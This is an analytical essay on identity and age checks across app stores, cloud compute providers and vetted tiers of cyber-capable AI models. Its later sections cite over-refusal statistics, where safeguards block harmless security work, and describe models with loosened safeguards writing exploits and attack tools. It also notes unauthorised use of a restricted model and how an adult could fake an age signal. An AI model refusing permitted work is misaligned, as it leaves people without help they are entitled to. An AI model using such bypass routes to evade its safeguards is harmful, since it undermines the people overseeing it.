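Utah also lets a developer ask the app store to stop minors from downloading its app. Wiley Rein suggests that developers whose apps aren't meant for minors consider this. The advice makes sense for a gambling company, but a cautious developer might also block teenagers from a news or health app because that is cheaper than working out what the law requires for them.

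California's law creates a similar incentive without offering a block. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that the law has no parental consent rule and doesn't specify how a developer should respond to the age signal. But a developer who receives the signal is legally considered to have "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, which can trigger duties under other laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls this a "recipe for censorship" because developers may restrict lawful material to avoid liability.

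Something similar happened in Britain within days of its new rules. In August 2025 the BBC found that X and Reddit had hidden some posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza from users who hadn't proved their age. X had also restricted a speech made in Parliament about grooming gangs. Adults could see the posts after a check, but those who didn't want to give a company a face scan or their passport lost access to lawful political speech.

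### Adults in spaces meant for children

A service that separates children from adults must also keep adults from passing as children, because an adult who does so gains access to a group made up largely of children. A high pass mark doesn't help with this. With the same standard deviation of 3 years, the software would estimate about 16% of 19-year-olds to be under 16. Admitting only people estimated to be under 13 would cut that share to about 2%, but would turn away 63% of 14-year-olds.

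Roblox, a gaming platform with tens of millions of young users, began requiring age checks for chat worldwide in January 2026. It estimates users' ages from their faces and mostly limits chat to people of similar ages. Wired reported soon afterwards that eBay sellers were offering accounts already verified as belonging to children, some for about $4. The software had also placed some adults in groups for teenagers and some children in groups for adults.

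These reports don't show how often adults got in or whether any of them harmed a child. Adults also posed as children on Roblox before the checks, when they only had to type a false birth date, so even an unreliable check may have made posing harder. But children may now be less wary of strangers because they believe the platform has confirmed that everyone in the group is about their age.

An adult who wants to pass as a child can fake California's signal more easily than a face scan. The adult can set up a phone, declare that its main user is 12 and open an app that relies on the signal. The app has to override the signal only if it has its own clear and convincing information that the user is older.

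### Effects in Britain and Australia

Britain began enforcing strict age checks for pornography and some other harmful material on 25 July 2025. About three months later Ofcom, the communications regulator, said visits to pornography sites had fallen by almost a third. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, reported a 77% fall in its British traffic. The gap between the two figures is consistent with Aylo's complaint that users were moving to sites without checks, though Aylo has a commercial interest in saying so. In February 2026 Aylo stopped admitting British users who hadn't already verified their age.

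Some of the missing visitors were still visiting but used a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. Ofcom estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the rules to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Neither the traffic figures nor the VPN figures separate children from adults.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in American states. After states passed age-verification laws, searches for Pornhub, which complied or withdrew, fell by 51%. Searches for a large rival that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. Searches are an imperfect measure of visits, but Lang and colleagues compared each state with similar states that had no such law, so general trends are unlikely to explain the result.

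Supporters can reasonably answer that a check can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined 17-year-old. In a survey for the Children's Commissioner for England before the new rules, 59% of young people said they had come across online pornography by accident. A child who isn't looking for pornography is unlikely to install a VPN to reach it, and Ofcom reported that the ten most popular pornography sites had all introduced checks. So some of the fall in visits probably comes from children the rules were meant to protect, even if many adults account for the rest.

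Australia went further on 10 December 2025, when it required ten large social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. By mid-January 2026 the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the government. This is strong evidence that the platforms could identify many young users once the law required it, often from information they already held.

The government's figure is weaker evidence about how many children stopped using social media. It equals more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 16, so some children must have had several, and some accounts may have been inactive. A child who lost an account could also open another with a false age or watch videos without logging in. The figure doesn't measure sleep, bullying or mental health, which were the main reasons for the law.

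### Chatbots

Companies that run AI chatbots have started to check ages too. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting ChatGPT users' ages from signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is active. Adults it mistakenly classifies as under 18 can restore full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an identity-check company. As at Discord, adults have to submit more information only if the first check gets their age wrong.

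Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). An operator that chooses the second option doesn't have to collect documents or label anyone as a child, but adults have to use the more restricted version.

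## Customer checks for computing power

Unlike an age check, a check on customers who rent computing power can exempt nearly all of them, because training one of the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and few customers order that much. Many developers rent those chips from cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which run large data centres. Some researchers and companies want these providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to establish who a customer is, who owns it and how risky it is.

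### Egan and Heim's proposal

Microsoft was already calling for customer checks for computing power when Egan and Heim (2023) turned the idea into a detailed plan in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They worried about a gap in American export controls, because a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy the best American chips could still rent them over the internet. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to know who was building the most powerful models in the United States.

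Their scheme applies above a threshold, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations a customer's rented chips perform. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total without seeing the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a few models at the time. The provider would get warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached it without completing the checks.

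A customer above the threshold would supply proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also name its beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it) and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. The provider would check this against official registries and ask in general terms what the computing power was for.

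The provider would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs that a customer who had ordered chips to run a finished model was training a new one. It would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest basing this profile on sanctions lists and unexplained funding, but also on strong links to a "country of concern". Evidence of such links could include a manager's current affiliation with a research institution from that country.

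Finally, the government could order a provider to pause or end a customer's service. Egan and Heim saw this as an advantage over controls on chip sales, because nobody can recall an exported chip. They advised against a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would lose American companies business and encourage China to build its own supply. They wanted to restrict large-scale access only for organisations on the Entity List, the American government's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled goods.

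### A wider role for providers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed four jobs for cloud providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying customers and their activities, and enforcing rules by restricting access. As enforcers, providers might refuse to run an unlicensed model or shut down an AI system that was behaving like a computer worm.

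Heim and colleagues argue that computing providers can do much of this checking without breaching confidentiality. Providers can probably tell, mostly from information they already have, whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used. Without access to code and data, they can't tell what data the model was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Further research might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

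Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases providers should keep their records to themselves and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, though very large training runs might justify automatic reports. They acknowledge that new reporting duties must be weighed against "the potential for misuse or government overreach", but expect privacy problems to be limited because the scheme concerns a few large companies and privacy law mainly protects individuals. This is less reassuring under Egan and Heim's plan, which would put the home addresses of a company's owners in its file.

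They also cite aviation security as a precedent, since airlines already keep passenger records and verify identities. But such records can later be used for immigration enforcement, as happened with Secure Flight.

### From 32,000 chips to 32

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set an interim reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Suppose one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Then the training run needs:

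10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a developer would need about 32,000 chips for the whole period. The table shows the results for lower thresholds, with an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Threshold in operations | Chips needed for 90 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | $139 million |
| 10²⁵ | about 3,200 | $13.9 million |
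| 10²⁴ | about 320 | $1.4 million |
| 10²³ | about 32 | $139,000 |

With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, only the largest AI developers would have to identify themselves. Egan and Heim expected most customers' use to be either far below a high threshold or above it, so a small adjustment would hardly change the list. Cutting the threshold to 10²³, a thousandth as much, would lengthen the list considerably by adding start-ups and well-funded university groups.

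Regulators may have good reasons to lower the threshold. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, a regulator who wants to keep track of such models has to lower it from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. The list can also grow while the threshold stays the same, because faster chips make large runs cheaper. Egan and Heim proposed regular reviews, which could raise the threshold if society became better at managing the risks. They accepted that the threshold would miss some dangerous models, including specialised ones that need little computing power but raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons.

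Developers could also split their work to stay under the limit. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by making several smaller deposits, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Similarly, a developer could divide a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among ten providers, each of which would see only 10²⁵. Splitting makes training less efficient, because chips that train a model together exchange data constantly and work best in one place. Egan and Heim suggest that providers could catch split orders with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the customers two companies have in common without revealing the others. But American competition law may restrict such sharing.

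### The 2024 proposal

The first American attempt at a general rule had a much wider reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed it in January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The proposal combined two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. President Biden's order added the training of AI models.

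Providers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could restrict the accounts of a foreigner with a record of malicious use. If a significant number of people in a foreign jurisdiction were misusing American servers, the Secretary could also restrict accounts for people there, including those who had done nothing wrong.

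Only the reports on AI training depended on a model's size, so the identity check could apply to a foreigner renting one small server. Although the duty concerned foreigners, a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking Americans for information too. According to earlier comments to the bureau, providers didn't all ask new customers the same questions, but they normally required an email address and a payment method.

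The standards would have affected small companies as well as large ones. The i2Coalition, which wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), is a trade group for web hosts, cloud providers and domain registrars, most of them small or medium-sized. The bureau said its standards would take a provider's size into account, and it offered exemptions to providers with good programmes against abuse.

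Critics also doubted that the checks would catch capable attackers. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts to stay hidden in American networks. Checking a customer's identity when an account is opened does not stop an intruder who later logs in as that customer.

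The proposal then stalled. The AI law database AGORA still listed it as not enacted in a March 2025 copy of its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that Biden's order, one of the proposal's two legal bases, is no longer in force. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was due to ask the government again on 8 December 2026 to make cloud providers screen AI customers and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Smith argued that this would add protection against misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Cloud providers can control who rents chips to run these models, even though the developers can't control who runs them.

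### The November 2026 rule

Customer checks did become law by another route. In 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power over the internet didn't fall under export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from Wiley Rein, explains that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this exception considerably.

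The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced chips based on American technology. Exporters need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. If a data centre starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator may need the licence.

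To comply, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including whether people in those countries directly or indirectly own or control them. But the licence requirement depends on where the company or its parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese citizen who works for a French company doesn't trigger it. A Shanghai company that rents enough computing power triggers it whatever the intended use, even if the company makes hospital software. The main exemption for a particular use covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

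Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 760 chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule measures capacity at one time rather than total operations, but it affects much smaller customers than a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would.

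Data centres that share work and operate as a single unit count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across linked sites. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials will decide applications case by case.

Under American export law, a company can't defend itself by saying it didn't ask questions. The law's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. An operator that can't trace a customer's owners therefore has a reason to refuse the customer.

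### What a register of large customers would reveal

Egan and Heim's plan would create records that spies, rivals and governments would want. At a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, most of the customers' names would already be well known, but the timing, size and location of their training runs often aren't. A foreign intelligence service trying to steal a model would find it useful to know which data centre to break into, and might also want the owners' home addresses. So f, the share of listed parties an attacker couldn't have found otherwise, may be close to zero for the names of the largest developers but much higher for the other details. At a lower threshold, some names would be secret too, such as those of start-ups that haven't announced what they are building.

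Removing the names wouldn't help much when the list is short. Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could use aggregated and anonymised data to follow trends in computing. Suppose a government reports that five customers used 9 × 10²⁶ operations in total, and four of them have publicly announced runs that add up to 7 × 10²⁶. Anyone can work out that the fifth used 2 × 10²⁶, and may be able to guess who it is.

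The provider that keeps the records may also compete with the customer. Google and Microsoft both rent out chips and develop AI models. They already know how many chip-hours each customer buys, but KYC would also give them the customer's stated purpose. If providers also compared records to catch orders split between them, a customer's plans could reach several rivals unless the providers limited what they shared.

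Egan and Heim describe KYC as a flexible foundation that officials could later use to enforce other rules, such as safety standards for AI developers. That flexibility would also let a government use KYC reports to pressure a company for reasons unrelated to safety, since it could order the provider to suspend the company's service. Requiring a warrant for most records, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would make this harder.

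### From risk to origin

American policy on renting chips to Chinese companies has come to depend less on what the customer is doing and more on where it is from. In May 2025 the bureau warned that companies might need a licence to supply chips or cloud services for training Chinese companies' models. According to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, the warning applied if the supplier knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The November 2026 rule requires no such link.

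The bureau already used the headquarters test for sales of the chips themselves and restated it in guidance that May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round those controls through data centres in third countries. A practical argument for the test is that a provider can usually find out where a company has its headquarters but can't see what the company is training, and a model built for business can later serve an army.

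The rule is meant to keep computing power from Chinese AI developers, so excluding them isn't an inversion. It would be an exclusion inversion if a data centre also refused a Canadian company because its founder was born in China, or a Singaporean one because a Chinese investor owned a small share. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese-headquartered customers from the rest, but an operator might find it simpler to have no customers with Chinese connections.

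The rule also applies an origin test to whole countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so a local company can face a delay that an American competitor in the same country avoids. Neither test depends on an individual's nationality, unlike the 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two AI models.

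A similar change is under way in banking. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes a proposal by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which enforces the rules against money laundering. It confirms that banks may ask about the immigration status of a business's owners when other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number to identify an owner. WilmerHale warns that future authorities may examine why banks asked these questions and whether they passed the answers to immigration enforcement.

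### How banks came to refuse lawful customers

Banks have decades of experience with KYC, and they have often responded by dropping whole categories of customer, a practice known as de-risking. The reason is largely arithmetic. Let m be the yearly profit from a customer, k the cost of checking it, q the chance that it is still a criminal after passing the check, and F the penalty for serving a criminal. The bank gains from accepting the customer only when

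m > k + q·F

For a small charity, m might be $20,000 and k $5,000, with q at one in a thousand and F at $50 million. The right side is then $5,000 + $50,000 = $55,000, so the bank loses by accepting the charity, even though 999 of every 1,000 such charities are honest. The bank would accept a large company that brings in $10 million a year at the same level of risk.

Penalties can be far larger than that. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to American authorities after admitting that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million, and that it had handled payments for sanctioned countries. The following year Barclays told most of its money-transfer customers, including Dahabshiil, that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil was the largest firm sending money to Somalia, where many families depended on relatives abroad and there was almost no formal banking.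 It won a temporary court order to keep its account. In 2015 a Californian bank that processed most transfers from the United States to Somalia also stopped doing so.

In 2015 the World Bank found that about half of the banking authorities it surveyed had seen a decline in correspondent banking, in which banks make payments for banks abroad. Among large international banks, the figure was 75%. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks along the Mexican border were limiting or refusing accounts for customers considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer scrutiny from regulators.

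Charities had similar trouble. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American group that campaigns on the issue, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported problems with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and about 6% had lost an account. When banking failed, 42% said they sometimes carried cash instead, so the checks pushed some money into a form that is harder to trace.

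These figures don't show how much of the withdrawal was due to KYC. Banks also close accounts that earn too little, and a manager may prefer to blame regulation. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. Their choices were therefore at least partly related to risk, but honest customers in those countries lost access along with dishonest ones.

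### What the checks achieve

Supporters of KYC can point to the HSBC case, since better checks would have made it harder for the traffickers to use the bank. Investigators also use the reports that banks file. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used them in investigations between 2015 and 2018. This estimate shows that the reports are useful, but it doesn't measure how much crime they prevent.

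The best-known estimate of results is much less encouraging. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime judged that authorities were seizing less than 1% of laundered money, and probably about 0.2%. But seizure figures don't count the crimes and sanctions violations that people never attempted because they expected a bank to stop them, and nobody has a reliable figure for those. On costs, Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on compliance in 2022.

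Enforcement affects the results too. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, as did customers' attempts to avoid being reported. Cloud providers might likewise ignore a scheme without penalties, while very large penalties would give them the same reason banks have to refuse doubtful customers.

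Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, are a weak point in any ownership check. For their book *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as clients who wanted to stay anonymous and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies. Almost half of the replies included no request for proper identification. Egan and Heim hoped that a new requirement for American companies to report their owners to the government would help, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

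De-risking is less likely at a high computing threshold than it was in banking. A customer that rents 760 chips all year at $2 per chip per hour pays about $13 million, enough to justify a careful check. A web host that earns a few dollars a month from each customer can't afford one, so the 2024 proposal carried a greater risk of careless refusals.

Checks can also help customers get access they would otherwise be refused. Until January 2026, the bureau presumed that it would deny licences to export certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the bureau now considers some applications case by case if exporters meet conditions that include KYC checks and safeguards on remote access.

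## Identity checks and trusted tiers for AI models

Cloud providers generally can't see what their customers do with rented chips, but a company that runs an AI model can screen the requests people send it. Screening still doesn't show why people are asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code, and who may want to fix them or to break in through them. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore begun to vet people as well as requests, and offer vetted customers models that refuse fewer requests.

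### Why refusing requests wasn't enough

Defenders often have to do what attackers do. An engineer who has just repaired a flaw may want a working exploit to test the repair. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a published flaw in React, which many websites use. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to attack a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a test service.

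Biology presents the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5.1 designed proteins for 12 biological targets and that nearly half of the designs bound to them, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. Proteins that bind tightly are the starting point for many drugs, but skill in designing molecules can also be used to do harm, as researchers showed when they switched a drug-design model to rewarding toxicity.

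Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which passes requests about life sciences research to Anthropic's Opus models. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and only vetted customers can use it.

Safeguards on public use also block harmless work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In September, Anthropic said its new safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than before, partly because it now let everyone use Fable to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits.

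### How OpenAI vets its users

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. That April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak.

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on extra account security before starting the identity check. Persona, which also handles ChatGPT's age appeals, runs the check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check covers a government identity document, KYC screening and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. Companies apply through an administrator and describe their security work.

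OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, as well as the risks. A purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an organisation's administrator still has to turn the access on for particular staff or projects. OpenAI forbids customers to pass this access on to their own customers.

On 10 August 2026 OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which relax different safeguards. At launch, Blue removed the separate software that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but left the model's trained refusals in place. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

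OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue can help with simpler jobs, but it made almost no difference on these requests.

The test measured whether a model would answer, not how good the answer was. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in another OpenAI test, which involved finding flaws and writing reports on them. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

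The gap between the tiers has since grown. At the end of November 2026, Blue loosened the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which required Red. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals. Individuals can no longer apply for Red, though a few may have it as an exception. Even organisations that already have Red need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

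### Anthropic's route from partners to applicants

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, use Claude Mythos Preview to test their defences. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 more on 2 June, among them companies in power, water, healthcare and communications.

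Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber capabilities. A week after the June expansion, it announced Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. It limited access to Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same model with safeguards lifted in some areas. After US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it for some American organisations. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to organisations in the United States.

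Security teams can now apply for Mythos 5.2, the version released in November, through a programme that Anthropic reorganised into three tiers on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
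| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Anthropic prohibits some activities in all three tiers, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

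All applicants must verify their identity or their business, and those seeking Red Team Access must also provide evidence of their work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, a public list of software flaws. A smaller firm that has neither must show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises its testing services publicly, employs at least two testers with professional certificates, and has done recent work, which it can demonstrate with a redacted client report, for example. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

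Applicants whom Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days. Those who ask for a high tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### Why a vetted account is worth stealing

Vetting can lead to a targeting inversion because it gives attackers a reason to go after the people who pass it. A thief who takes over a Red account could get a model that answers almost all advanced attack requests, while the model available to ordinary accounts refuses nearly all of them. The thief's requests would also appear to come from an approved defender.

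OpenAI's main protection is a hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. The key stores a secret that never leaves the device, and it proves that it holds the secret only to the website where the user registered the key. So a fake login page that tricks someone into typing a password still can't get a usable reply from the key.

OpenAI tightened this rule in stages. From 1 June 2026, individuals who used its most permissive models had to turn on *Advanced Account Security*, which accepted physical keys and also software passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. OpenAI then announced that all individual members would need a physical key from 1 September, and it was still giving them that date in August. OpenAI's current help page lists 1 October as the deadline for existing users, so they apparently got an extra month. Organisations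 can instead attest that their staff log in by a method that resists phishing.

The requirement can also lock out the people it protects. According to OpenAI, users who lose every key, sign-in method and recovery code may lose their accounts permanently. Members who stop meeting the security rules must repeat the identity check, and OpenAI doesn't promise to readmit them.

Even strong protection will sometimes fail when the list is long. Suppose a company has 5,000 vetted accounts and each has a 1% chance of being taken over in a year. It should expect 50 takeovers. If hardware keys cut the chance to 0.1%, it should expect five, but the chance of at least one is still:

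1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

These figures are illustrative and rest on the assumption that takeovers are independent. They show why the companies also need to limit what a thief can do after getting in. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users keep the number of valuable accounts small. Customers in its Defense Access tier must replace their API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days, and Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. OpenAI accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has put on an allowlist.

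None of these measures stops an approved employee from misusing the model, or malware from using it on a computer where an employee has already logged in. In April 2026, people without permission used Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

The companies therefore also monitor what vetted customers do, and the records they keep become another target. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos customers must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days. A security team's conversations with the model may describe flaws the team hasn't fixed yet, so a thief who stole these records could learn how to break into many companies. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and runs the automated monitoring there. This would spread out the records, but each customer would then have to protect its own.

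### Partners whose names are public

Some members of these programmes are easy to identify. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had signed up by 16 April 2026, including Bank of America and Zscaler. In May, Anthropic began telling its Glasswing partners that they could generally disclose their involvement, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Partners could also share their findings, which helps other companies fix the same flaws.

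Being named probably adds little danger for a large bank, since criminals already have plenty of reasons to attack it. They learn more when the announcement names a small, little-known security firm. Either way, they still have to find out which employees have access.

The rules for proving expertise may make those employees easier to find. Anthropic asks organisations to name their testing team's leader when they apply for Red Team Access as an in-house or government team. It accepts conference talks and published research as evidence, and prefers evidence it can check through public links. Anthropic doesn't publish the applications, but an attacker who knows that a company belongs to the programme can look up which of its staff give talks about breaking into computers and send them a convincing fake message. Many security researchers already publish under their own names to build a reputation,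 so f, the share whom attackers couldn't have found otherwise, may be low for them. It would be higher for a team that had not published or given talks until it needed evidence for an application.

### What researchers found in Persona's code

OpenAI and Anthropic both send applicants to Persona for identity checks. In February 2026, security researchers reported that Persona had left readable source code for part of its system on a publicly accessible server. The code described 269 checks, some of which compared a person's name or face with watchlists. Other modules prepared reports for government agencies, like those banks file about suspicious customers.

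Persona replied that the files were a readable version of code that users' browsers already download and contained no customer data. This answers the concern about a data leak, but the researchers were more concerned about what the system could do with people who submit a passport to use a chatbot.

Persona also serves banks, which need these features for their own KYC checks, so its code would include all of them even if an AI company used only a few. The code therefore doesn't show which features OpenAI or Anthropic turned on, what happened when a name matched, or whether anybody sent a report about an AI customer to a government. Contracts, account settings and logs would show this.

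OpenAI has said that its vetting includes know-your-customer (KYC) checks, so it may well screen applicants against lists. An applicant who fails may never learn whether a list was the reason, because OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

Watchlist matching produces many false alarms when very few applicants are on a list. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 10 of them are on a sanctions list, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 200. It will flag about 500 innocent people along with the 10, so about 98% of its matches will be mistakes. A human reviewer could clear most of the 500 by comparing birth dates and addresses. An innocent applicant who isn't told why they were flagged doesn't know which mistake to correct.

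When companies share an identity-check supplier, the risk is also more concentrated. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* notes that Persona also estimates ages for Roblox. If Persona's software misreads a certain kind of document, the same person could fail checks at several companies.

### Anthropic's identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced identity checks on Claude, its chatbot, for what it called a "small number of cases." Users, not only security specialists, may have to complete one to use certain capabilities or as part of a routine check for abuse.

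The user photographs a physical government identity document and may also have to take a live selfie. A new privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and covers the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona also collects a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. If the template leaks, the user can't replace it like a password.

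According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic sets the rules for how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic doesn't store copies, but its staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data or share it for marketing.

This arrangement keeps the documents separate from Anthropic's record of conversations, so a thief who broke into only one of the two companies would get less. The documents could still leak, as Discord's identity photos did from a customer support system. Someone could also still link a name to conversations later, because Anthropic can look up the verified identity behind an account.

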